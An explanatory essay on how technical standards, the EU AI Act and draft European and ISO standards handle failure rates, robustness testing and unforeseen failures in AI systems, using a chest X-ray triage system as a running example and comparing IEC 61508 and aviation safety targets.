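# Technical standards for AI systems that behave probabilistically and can fail in unforeseen ways

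## What a technical standard does and why AI systems are hard to write one for

A technical standard is a document that sets out what a product, service or way of working should be like and, usually, how to check that it is. ISO/IEC's *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019) defines a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are standards bodies, as are CEN and CENELEC in Europe and the national bodies that most countries have. Their standards range from the dimensions of shipping containers to the JPEG image format.

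After someone makes the case for a new standard, a committee drafts it and the draft goes out for public comment, normally for at least 60 days. The standards body then approves, publishes and maintains the text. The process requires consensus, which means that no important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. Unanimity isn't required, so the committee's leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition but may then record it and carry on. This rule probably makes it tempting to leave out a disputed number, such as the failure rate that society should tolerate.

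### How a voluntary document comes to bind people

A standard does not itself oblige anyone to follow it, but legislation or a contract can create that obligation by referring to it, as ISO/IEC (2021) explains in its drafting rules for committees. Even without legislation, contracts and reputation can lead many organizations to adopt a standard. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) reported more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017 for ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, although certifying one facility can cost upwards of $100,000.

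In European product law, the legislature writes broad requirements into a law and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the European Commission asks a European standards body for a standard and sets its required content and deadline. The body has a month to accept or refuse. Only representatives of the national standards bodies decide whether to adopt the finished text. If the text satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A European standard that has completed this process is called a harmonised standard.

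Once a standard is cited in the Journal, a product that meets it enjoys a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities take it to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, and only those, unless someone shows otherwise. Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies this rule to AI. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, which many of these standards are meant to serve. Some product laws also let a manufacturer assess its own product against harmonised standards, with no outside assessor. In the same 2026 act, lawmakers confirmed that manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI. In those cases, a problem that the standard omits can reach the market without an outside check.

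Checking whether a product meets a standard is called conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) defines it as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, and testing, inspection, auditing and certification all fall under it. An assessor checks the product only against the specified requirements, so the assessment does not cover dangers missing from them.

### Process requirements and performance requirements

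Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a requirement must convey "objectively verifiable criteria". In practice, this means that two competent inspectors should reach the same verdict on whether it has been met.

A process requirement specifies what an organisation must do. ISO 9001, the quality management standard, is the best-known collection of them. A bakery working to a standard of this type might have to log every complaint about a loaf and what it did in response, and an auditor would check the log rather than the bread. A performance requirement specifies the result a product must achieve in a test. For example, a ladder must carry a stated load for a stated time without bending out of shape, so a laboratory applies the load for that time and then inspects the ladder.

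Process requirements are attractive where nobody can yet measure the result well, because an auditor can still verify them. But the audit covers only the process. Cihon credits ISO 14001 with spreading sustainable practices among middling firms and adds that it has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems. Solving those would be a lot to ask of any standard, but the 360,000 certificates show only how many organisations have a management system, not how much pollution was avoided.

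### Three kinds of bound

Suppose a hospital installs a system that flags new chest X-rays that seem to show something urgent, such as a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. Its makers trained it on past images labeled with radiologists' findings. It will sometimes miss an urgent case and sometimes flag a harmless one. What could a standard guarantee about it?

A standard could limit the failure rate by requiring that the system miss no more than a stated fraction of urgent cases. This fraction is the acceptance threshold, and a system that exceeds it fails the standard.

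Any such promise can be limited to certain conditions of use, for example to adult patients, images taken from the front and certain makes of scanner. Engineers call this set of inputs and conditions the operating domain. Standards bodies are used to such limits because, under their drafting rules, a document needs to be complete only within its stated scope.

A bound on consequences limits the harm a failure can do, whatever caused it. If a radiologist reads every unflagged image within a fixed number of hours, a miss delays the reading by at most that long, though even that delay may be too long for some patients.

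A failure rate means little without the conditions it applies to, since a system that does well on adults may do badly on infants. A limit on the consequences of failure is more robust. It doesn't depend on knowing why the system fails, but it does require a fallback that doesn't fail at the same time. This can't be taken for granted, because radiologists who come to trust a system's flags may read the unflagged scans less carefully.

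*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) borrows a scheme from disaster planning that splits risk into three parts: hazard (the source of harm), exposure (the people and things in its way) and vulnerability (how badly the hazard would hurt them). Planners can't stop an earthquake, but they can limit how many people live in the zone and make buildings withstand shaking. If we apply the scheme loosely to a fallible machine, limiting its failure rate reduces the hazard, limiting its use mostly reduces exposure, and capping the consequences of failure reduces vulnerability. Limits on use and caps on consequences can reduce risk even when nobody can predict the next failure.

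### Where AI systems strain the usual method

Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged it difficult in practice to write precise standards for a technology as new and complex as AI, and to address harms such as discrimination or invasion of privacy, which leave no physical damage to measure. Newness matters because a standard is supposed to rest on consolidated science and experience, though AI would be hard to standardise even if it were mature. ISO and IEC do have lesser document types for immature subjects, including the Technical Specification, for work still under development, and the Technical Report, which cannot contain requirements.

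Engineers normally specify what a component should do, build it, and check it against the specification. Developers of a trained system skip most of the first step. They supply examples and an objective, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples well. No document lists the right answer for each possible input, so inspectors can check the finished system against little besides more examples.

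A fuller specification would help only partly. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that a safety function that adapts to its situation can meet its specification and still be unsafe in an unforeseen edge case. The paper also identifies a gap in existing safety standards. Engineers apply the standards' probabilistic targets only to random hardware faults and treat every software fault as systematic, meaning a design mistake to remove rather than a failure that might be accepted at some rate. An X-ray classifier that routinely misses a few cases fits neither category.

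Some AI systems, including most chatbots, can also give different outputs when run twice on the same input, because they pick each word partly at random. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, contrasts a language model with a bridge, which an engineer can sign off with near-complete confidence because it does not change as cars drive over it. It says that an AI system given the same input twice will produce two different outputs, by design, but this is not true of all AI systems. An ordinary image classifier with fixed weights returns the same score for the same X-ray every time, and its results are uncertain only because nobody knows which images will arrive tomorrow. A laboratory testing a chatbot therefore has to repeat each input many times as well as sample many inputs, whereas repeating inputs to the classifier would waste money.

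Context is harder to deal with. *Safe AI* (2022) observes that people mainly turn to AI for situations whose full details they cannot know ahead of time. The systems that most need a well-described operating domain are therefore hard to write a standard for, because people bought them for domains they could not fully describe.

Systems also change after release. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that may show "adaptiveness after deployment", and providers also update systems that do not learn in use. Even if a system stays the same, its surroundings can change, as when a hospital buys new scanners or admits different patients. European standards are slow by comparison, taking six years on average to develop (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The Commission wants to cut that to four years with a new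 regulation, which would repeal the 2012 one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). A committee that started work in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, would finish around December 2026 if it took the average time.

Finally, nobody can test an AI system on every possible input. A greyscale image a thousand pixels square, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number about 2.4 million digits long. Nearly all of them are noise, but the ones that look like a chest X-ray still outnumber any collection a laboratory could assemble. A bridge also faces endlessly many possible loads, but a beam that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, so engineers can cover a great many untested cases with a few well-chosen tests. Assessors have no comparably general rule for inferring that a classifier that got one X-ray right will get a similar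 one right.

### Randomness, ignorance and failures nobody thought of

People tend to lump all of this together as "uncertainty", which hides what a standard could do about each part. It helps to write down the usual calculation. Zanotti and colleagues describe risk assessment as typically a form of expectation, in which the probability of an unwanted event weights the size of its consequences. Over a list of n such events that gives

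expected harm = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

where each p is the probability of an event on the list and each m is how bad it would be. The AI Act defines risk in the same spirit, as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm.

A well-measured p expresses known randomness. Long testing can establish what share of collapsed lungs the X-ray system misses, but no amount of testing can show which patient it will miss next. A standard can address this kind of randomness fairly easily by setting a threshold and prescribing how to measure p.

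Sometimes the p exists but nobody has estimated it. The hospital may not know how the system performs on children because no one has tried it on them. More testing would reduce this ignorance. A standard can require the test, or it can keep children out of the operating domain until someone has run it.

An unanticipated failure is a term missing from the sum. Examples are hard to give, since anything one can name joins the list, so hindsight has to supply them. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted itself apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, four months after it opened. Its designers had allowed for wind pushing steadily on the structure and had not reckoned with wind setting the deck in motion. Driving more lorries across it would have taught them nothing. (The confidence that engineers now place in bridges is real, but they acquired some of it in this way.)

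Statistical testing can catch failures that nobody foresaw. An assessor who tests the system on a random sample of the hospital's real cases and counts its misses will find failures in proportion to how often they happen, without needing to have predicted their cause. But a failure has to be common enough to appear in the sample, and ruling out rare ones takes very large samples. The conditions of use also have to resemble those in which the sample was taken. Finally, the scoring has to count the event as a failure, which it may not if, for example, the system's flags gradually change how radiologists work.

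Philosophers and economists have long distinguished risk, where one can assign probabilities to what may happen, from uncertainty, where one cannot. People usually trace this distinction to the economist Frank Knight. The textbook case of risk is a fair die, where the player knows every outcome and the chance of each. In much real engineering, assessors cannot defend a single probability but can offer an interval. Zanotti and colleagues reserve the term "severe uncertainty" for cases that such methods cannot handle. Their main example is general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks, including some their makers never trained them for. Anyone can foresee that somebody will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but it is not clear how anyone could put a probability on that before large-scale release. Estimating exposure and vulnerability is no easier, since nobody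 knows who will use the system or for what.

The malware case is on the list, but without a probability. Uncertainty in the philosophers' sense therefore includes expected events whose probability nobody can quantify, as well as unanticipated failures.

A standards body's requirements have to be objectively verifiable, so subjective probabilities are of little use to it. On a subjective Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, so anyone can give odds on malware or anything else, and there is no line between risk and uncertainty. That may be right as a theory of belief, but two assessors with the same file can honestly hold different odds, and there may be no test before release that settles which of them is right.

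The difficulty of writing a standard depends heavily on the system. Zanotti and colleagues accept that a full estimate of risk might be feasible for AI built on explicit symbolic rules and kept in a controlled environment. The X-ray system's risk is harder to estimate because its behaviour is learned and its surroundings change. But it has one task, the hospital can describe its patients, and the correct diagnosis usually becomes clear eventually, so much of the information needed to write a standard for it can be measured.

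## What general AI standards require and what they leave open

The European Union's AI Act sets out most of its requirements for "high-risk" systems in Articles 9 to 15. High-risk systems are, roughly, those that help make important decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan, or that serve as a safety part in a product the EU already regulates, such as a lift. Article 9, on managing risk, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, matter most for systems that fail some of the time.

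### What the law asks for

Article 9 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate these risks for normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then take measures against them. The risk that remains, which engineers call residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". Lawmakers did not specify who makes this judgment. In practice the provider makes it first, and an outside assessor or a public authority may disagree later.

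Under this wording, a failure counts as foreseeable if a competent provider would have thought of it, even if the actual provider carelessly missed it. The analysis doesn't cover failures that no competent provider would have thought of. The Act deals with these only after release, once someone has encountered them. Providers must evaluate any further risks that show up in post-market monitoring, which is their collection and review of experience with the system in use.

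Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A probabilistic threshold allows a system to fail at some rate and still pass, which existing safety standards do not allow for software. The provider chooses the thresholds but must set them before testing, so it can't look at the results and then pick thresholds the system already meets.

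Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance for as long as the system is in use. Robustness means, roughly, that the system keeps working when conditions get worse. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used, so a buyer gets a figure but no assurance that it exceeds any minimum. Providers may achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans, which limit the consequences of failures rather than how often they happen.

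The Commission's proposal for the Act was stricter on paper than the final version, requiring providers to reduce residual risk "as far as possible" in light of the state of the art. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* calls that criterion unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and prefers the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs against benefits. For example, the makers of the X-ray system from the previous section, which flags urgent scans, could always reduce the risk a bit more by collecting another year of images, and could eliminate it by not selling the system. The final Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible" and requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", without specifying how much is too much.

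### Which supporting standards exist

European lawmakers expected standards to give words like "appropriate" and "acceptable" a technical meaning. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write these standards by April 2025, and later extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the AI Act lists by name, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

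By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard existed, EN 18286 on quality management. The national standards bodies voted down its draft in an enquiry that closed in January 2026, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) counted 1,288 comments on the draft. The committee revised the text and published it in July, and it became a harmonised standard in October.

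EN 18286 consists largely of process requirements. BSI, Britain's national standards body, says in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) that the standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The October 2025 draft, sampled in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on staff competence, data management, validation, changes to the system, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. Its introduction equates quality with compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. An auditor can use such a text to check that the X-ray company has a procedure for validating its system and follows it, but not to find out how many collapsed lungs the system may miss. Following EN 18286 also doesn't create a presumption that the system is accurate enough for Article 15.

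The other standards are still drafts or projects. The table gives the latest stage found for the main ones in four sources: *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité; iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *AI trustworthiness framework*; and *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German national standards body. The prefix "prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final.

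| Document | Subject | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised standard since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026; German comment period ended 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and -3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
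| prEN 18229-4 and -5 | Accuracy; robustness | Projects begun in August 2026 |

The last row is a problem because accuracy and robustness are the subjects on which Article 15 most needs further detail. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that the committee had planned to cover both in a single document, on which work began in May 2025. The committee later split the subject into two new projects, one on accuracy and one on robustness, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both. That leaves about 16 months between the start of work and the date when the first high-risk rules apply.

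If the accuracy standard is late, the legal duty still applies, and providers have to work out what "appropriate" means without a harmonised standard. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice, which, as European Parliament Research notes, carries no presumption of conformity.

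### The draft standard on risk management

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, is meant to turn Article 9 into a procedure. The X-ray system can illustrate the steps.

The company's management first adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the company uses it to set criteria for each residual risk and for all of them together. It then writes down the system's intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a tired doctor taking an unflagged scan as an all-clear. Next, the company identifies the hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. For example, if the system misses a collapsed lung, the scan could go to the back of the queue, and the patient could be injured by waiting hours for treatment.

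For each such chain of events, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm and compares the result with its criteria. It plans and runs tests, possibly including some in a real hospital. It adds controls in a set order of preference, verifies that they work, and evaluates the risk that remains after each one. Finally, it evaluates the overall residual risk and reviews the whole process. It keeps collecting information before and after release so that it can return to an earlier step if it finds something new.

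This procedure is sensible, and an assessor can check every step. Its weak point is the list of hazards, because a hazard missing from it gets no estimate and no control of its own. The draft includes an annex of examples, which should help a company avoid missing hazards that others already know about. For hazards nobody knows about, the procedure relies on information that comes in after release, as Article 9 does.

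Under the standard's scope clause, providers must set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the standard itself "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If one X-ray company accepts a system that misses 1% of urgent cases and a competitor accepts one that misses 10%, they could both have followed the procedure and documented it fully. If the Commission eventually cites the standard in the Official Journal, both could claim the presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers, and an authority would have to show that 10% is too many.

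The competitor would not be entirely free to set its own criteria. The draft requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. If rival systems miss 2% of urgent cases, a company that settles for 10% will have trouble defending its criteria. But this test is relative to what other systems achieve, so if all the systems on the market are poor, a poor one counts as state of the art.

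According to a note to the definition, the state of the art means accepted good practice and does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". This keeps companies' duties from changing with each new preprint. But many methods for finding unexpected failures in AI are still experimental, so a provider could often leave them out and still meet the definition. By the time a practice is generally accepted, few people may still use the systems it was designed for.

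### Other frameworks that leave the level open

This arrangement has a precedent in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. As iTeh Standards' *Medical devices* notes, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The AI draft borrows some of its vocabulary from that standard.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart of the quality management standard ISO 9001. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. An auditor can certify an organisation's management system against it even if the organisation's AI performs poorly. CEN and CENELEC sent the standard out for comment in November 2025 as a possible European standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* gives January 2028 as the European version's publication date, a month after the first high-risk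 rules start to apply.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, carries no presumption of conformity, and divides risk management into four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. The White House called for a revision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but the requested changes concerned subjects such as misinformation and climate change, and would not add failure rates.

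### The draft standard on statistical robustness tests

Performance requirements need tests, and the most detailed attempt at a general set is a series ISO and IEC are writing on the robustness of neural networks, the kind of trained system behind most current AI. Part 1 (2021) is an overview published as a Technical Report, so it contains no requirements. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which are attempts to prove a property mathematically. Part 3, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods and is a draft dated December 2025. Voting on it closed in April 2026. ISO still listed it as under development in June, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

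ISO's draft calls a system robust if it keeps performing equally well "under any circumstances". Nobody can test that, since "any circumstances" includes ones nobody has thought of. The draft calls this a general goal and breaks it into narrower properties that a laboratory can measure. Its method starts from the "domain", the set of inputs the system is supposed to handle, which corresponds to the operating domain described in the previous section.

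In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside that region. The draft's example is a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, which should cope with background chatter, a cheap microphone or rare words. Out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions outside the region, such as Austrian German. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers gives users an idea of what to expect, but does not mean it was designed for those speakers.

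The draft also treats a change in the mix of ordinary cases as a robustness concern. Suppose the recogniser gets 95% of men's sentences right and 85% of women's. It scores 90% with equal numbers of each, but 87% if 80% of the speakers are women, even though the system has not changed and was built for all of these speakers. This is a simple case of distribution shift. The draft places it under out-of-domain robustness in one clause, then discusses distribution shift in general under the in-domain heading. The classification matters because an organisation has to document which of the two properties it is assessing.

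The organisation must also document its domain of use, the unusual conditions it will consider and, where the method needs it, the behaviour it expects. Tamponi and colleagues (2025) criticise general robustness requirements by asking "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". ISO's draft requires the organisation to answer both questions but accepts a wide range of answers. A company could test its X-ray system against image noise, pass, and report that the system is robust to noise without ever trying it on images from another maker's scanner. The report would be accurate, but it would mislead a hospital manager who read only the word "robust".

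Once the organisation has described its conditions, it can choose among several tests. One measures the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions:

drop = performance in expected conditions − performance in unexpected conditions

The system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold. Suppose one X-ray system catches 97% of urgent cases on the hospital's usual scanners and 90% on new ones, and another catches 70% and 68%. With a threshold of five percentage points, the second system passes and the first fails, although the first is far better on both sets of scanners. The draft treats performance as a separate property, so a buyer can't learn much from the word "robust" alone about how well a system works.

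Another test makes a specific change to many inputs and counts how often the system responds wrongly. For text, testers can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a web link to the end of a message, and check that the output stays the same. These tests take little effort because the changes can be automated and testers often don't need to know the right answer for each input. They cover only changes that somebody has thought of. The draft also calls for tests on "meaningful combinations" of changes, which leaves a large choice, since ten possible changes allow 1,013 combinations of two or more.

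Another group of methods estimates how likely the system is to violate a stated robustness property and compares this with a preset maximum. These methods can search widely for rare failures and produce examples for engineers to study. Some of the substitutes the draft allows are weaker. One treats a system's confidence in its outputs as a sign of robustness, but neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs, particularly on inputs unlike their training data. A classifier that labeled every unfamiliar image harmless with high confidence would score well on this measure.

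#### Who sets the thresholds

The organisation sets its own threshold for the main tests. It must do so before the assessment, based on the task, the context and accepted good practice, and must justify the choice in writing. It should normally set the threshold when the project starts, but may otherwise do so during development, in light of the system's baseline performance. This helps developers of a new kind of system, who often don't know at the start what is achievable, but it also means that a mediocre baseline can lead to a lower threshold.

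Under the draft, a system passes if its *measured* failure rate is below the threshold. The draft sets no minimum number of test cases and no confidence level (how often the procedure would give a correct bound if repeated many times). If the threshold is 1% and a company runs 20 tests, a system with a true failure rate of 5% has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of showing no failures, and would then pass with a measured rate of zero. The draft requires test data to represent the domain, so an assessor could object that 20 cases don't, but could not cite a minimum number from the standard.

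#### What the drafters concede about sampling

The document acknowledges several limits of its methods. The statistical methods are not "sound", a term from logic which here means that passing the test guarantees nothing about inputs that were not sampled. Two of the methods, which infer robustness from geometric properties of the network or its data, can only be used to compare one network with another. An analysis of which parts of an input influenced an output is valid only for that input, so a person who generalises from a few such analyses may amplify their own bias.

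The drafters' strongest warning concerns systems that act in a sequence of steps, where each action changes the next situation. Testers want to know whether such a system can ever reach a certain state, such as a robot arm entering the space where a worker stands. Sampling can miss the sequences that lead there, and the probability of the missed sequences is hard to estimate. The drafters therefore advise using statistical methods on such sequences only if the range of possible outputs is small enough and the sample is large enough to cover it. A thermostat might meet these conditions, but an AI agent that writes and runs its own code surely doesn't, and such agents are now in wide commercial use.

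Monitoring makes up for some of this. Under the draft, the operator must regularly collect data that represent actual use and check the system against the original thresholds, more often if the risk is higher. The draft also lets organisations achieve robustness without improving the network itself. For example, a system can detect unusual inputs and hand control to a person, in which case the laboratory tests how well it detects them. This is promising for failures that nobody listed, because the detector can work without a description of what will go wrong. However, it may miss an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner if the image looks normal.

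### The choices inside an accuracy figure

Article 15 treats accuracy as something a provider can declare in the instructions, but a single accuracy figure can depend on several decisions that the buyer never sees.

If a standard set a minimum accuracy of 95%, a useless system could pass and a useful one could fail. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chest X-rays show something urgent. A useful system might catch 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, which makes it right 949 times, an accuracy of 94.9%. A system that never flags anything is right 980 times, an accuracy of 98%.

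The obvious remedy is to report missed cases and false alarms separately, but someone then has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each extra case caught. The makers could lower the score at which the system flags a case, so that it catches 19 urgent cases and wrongly flags 147 harmless ones. Whether catching one more patient is worth 98 more false alarms depends on how many radiologists are on duty and what they would otherwise be doing. The software company may make this medical and staffing decision by setting a default score.

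The answers a system is tested against are also a matter of judgement. Radiologists sometimes disagree about a scan, and the accuracy figure depends on whether the company uses one radiologist's reading, the majority view of three, or the later diagnosis. Removing the scans they disagreed on would raise the figure, because those are usually the hard ones.

Testing a system that writes text requires first deciding what counts as an error. It may be fine for a chatbot to explain a prescription in different words each time, but giving a different dose each time is dangerous. ISO's draft addresses this in general terms by distinguishing stability, where the output should stay the same, from sensitivity, where it may vary within limits, and lets the organisation specify which it expects. Pharmacists have to decide how much variation is acceptable in an explanation of a prescription, and no general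 testing method can determine this.

### Whether a general standard could set the numbers

All these texts leave out numerical limits, with good reason, since a general standard can't set one failure rate for every use. A 5% error rate would be excellent for a system that suggests which photographs to delete but alarming for one that checks whether a railway crossing is clear. The right figure for a single product, such as one that flags medical scans, also depends on where it is used. A hospital where a radiologist reads every unflagged scan within the hour can tolerate more misses than a clinic where those scans may wait over a weekend. For harms to fundamental rights, even the unit of measurement is unclear, and the draft on risk management has an annex on how the protection of those rights varies.

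Numerical limits would therefore have to come from more specific standards. Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered scheme in which general standards work together with standards for particular sectors. Medical devices already have something like this. ISO 14971, which covers devices in general, sets no such limits, but ISO 15197, the standard for home blood glucose meters, does. At least 95% of a meter's readings must fall within 15% of the laboratory value, or within 15 milligrams per decilitre when the glucose level is low. A standards body could specify how wrong a meter may be, and how often, because a meter has one task, a laboratory can supply the right answer, and doctors know roughly how a wrong reading affects a patient.

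The X-ray system comes fairly close to meeting those conditions, so a sector standard for it looks feasible. A system that ranks job applicants doesn't, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Yet hiring is among the first uses the high-risk rules will cover, starting in December 2027. The main European projects in Portail Qualité's July 2026 list include standards for particular technical tasks, such as evaluating computer vision, but none for hiring or credit. The planned accuracy standard isn't sector-specific either, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

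The layered scheme is therefore weak in practice where general standards rely on sector standards that don't exist. The draft on risk management notes that other standards or regulations "can require" specific methods for a particular system. Where none does, the provider chooses the methods and has a commercial interest in the choice.

The variety of uses explains why a general standard can't say how many failures are too many, but not why it should leave open how to count them. A committee could require every provider to state how many cases it tested, where they came from and who decided the right answers, which would make as much sense for job applications as for X-rays. It could also require the upper end of the confidence interval for the failure rate, instead of the measured rate, to stay below the provider's threshold. Under that rule, at the usual 95% confidence level, the company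 with 20 clean tests could claim only that its system fails less than about 14% of the time, so it would not meet a 1% threshold.

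## How safety-engineering standards treat hazards nobody has listed

Some safety standards have set numerical limits for decades. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe, such as the circuit that shuts a valve when tank pressure gets too high. Several industries have adapted it. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, derives from it, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes.

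The numerical limits in IEC 61508 apply to "safety functions". ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats the definition of a safety function as one meant to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". Engineers therefore need a list of hazardous events before they can set any limit, so unlisted hazards fall into the same gap as in the European draft on AI risk management.

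### The failure-rate bands of IEC 61508

The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC's targets limit the average probability of failure when called on for functions needed no more than once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for those in frequent or constant use.

| Level | Probability of failing when called on | Dangerous failures per hour |
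|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach bursting point once in ten years without intervention, and the company will tolerate a burst once in 5,000 years. The shutdown circuit may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2. IEC 61508 turns a tolerable risk into an engineering target, but the company or its regulator still has to decide what risk is tolerable, much as in the AI drafts of the previous section.

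### Why software gets prescribed techniques instead of a rate

Relays wear out at random, so a manufacturer can run thousands of identical ones, count the failures and publish a failure rate. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 treats its faults as systematic, meaning they come from design mistakes. A program that divides by zero when the tank is empty will do so every time, but running a thousand copies on a full tank won't reveal the fault. Once engineers fix the fault, the old failure count no longer applies because the program has changed.

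A reasonable counterargument is that empty tanks turn up at some rate, so the program fails at some rate, which one could in principle estimate (though the rates at the higher levels are too low to demonstrate by testing alone). Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the subject controversial and confirms that IEC 61508 "deliberately" ignores such probabilities. The standard instead gives a component a "systematic capability", a grade that isn't based on a failure rate. A component needs a grade of at least 3 to serve in a SIL 3 function, and developers earn a higher grade mainly by using more of the listed techniques.

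ISO 26262 has a similar scheme for cars. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes its tables, which mark each software method as highly recommended, recommended or neither, according to how much safety depends on the part. To reach a SIL, a function must satisfy conditions on its hardware architecture, failure rate and systematic capability, according to a brochure from the equipment maker ABB. Calling a piece of software "SIL 3" therefore means that its developers met a process requirement, not that its failure rate was measured and fell within the SIL 3 band.

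This has worked fairly well for conventional software, because techniques such as code review compare a program with a specification. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) raise the problem that a trained system has no explicit specification. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above.

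### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Regulators require a catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on the rule, derives this figure from accident history.

1. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
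2. Failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10% of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. A new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together may happen at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour.
4. An aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, so each gets an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The first two steps are evidence, the third is a policy choice, and the guidance calls the 100 in the fourth an arbitrary assumption. Regulators needed that assumption because without it nobody could tell whether one system was acceptable before analysing every other system on the aircraft. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions instead of 100, each at its limit, catastrophic system failures would happen once per million hours, ten times the historical rate in step 2.

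In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach the same figure without using accident records. They start from American guidance that catastrophic failures should not be expected in the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Together, those aircraft make about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of some 90 minutes each, or 150 million to 1.5 billion hours. One failure in 1.5 billion hours is a rate of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or roughly 10⁻⁹.

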